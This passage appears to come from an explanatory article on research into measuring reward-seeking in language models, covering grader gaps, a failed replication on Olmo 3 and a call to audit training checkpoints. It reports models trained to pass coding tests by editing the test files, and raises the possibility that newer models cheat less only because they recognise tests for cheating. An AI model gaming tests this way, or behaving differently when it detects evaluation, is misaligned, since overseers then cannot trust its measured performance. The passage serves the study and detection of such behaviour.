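The method also picked out models known to exploit their scores. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the average grader gap was 33 points for one original model and 86 for its test-editing version. For the other pair, the gaps were 2 and 15 points.

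The evidence for the trend over training comes from a single run, and mostly from short tasks. The trend fits OpenAI's finding that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during the training of o3 and newer models. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a failure to find the effect is hard to interpret, because they needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked. The Olmo result may mean that the model is not reward-seeking, or that its copies did not absorb the beliefs well enough.

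In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers audit checkpoints during training as well as the finished model. A grader gap that grows from one checkpoint to the next is a warning even if every ordinary evaluation looks good. The method may stop working on models that can tell their beliefs have been altered.

If designers will use the very outputs they tested, such as a program or a crystal, it doesn't matter why the policy produced them. But a high success rate under evaluation is weaker evidence of what a model will do when nobody is checking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That result could mean the models have become more honest, or that they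 have become better at recognising what a test for cheating rewards.
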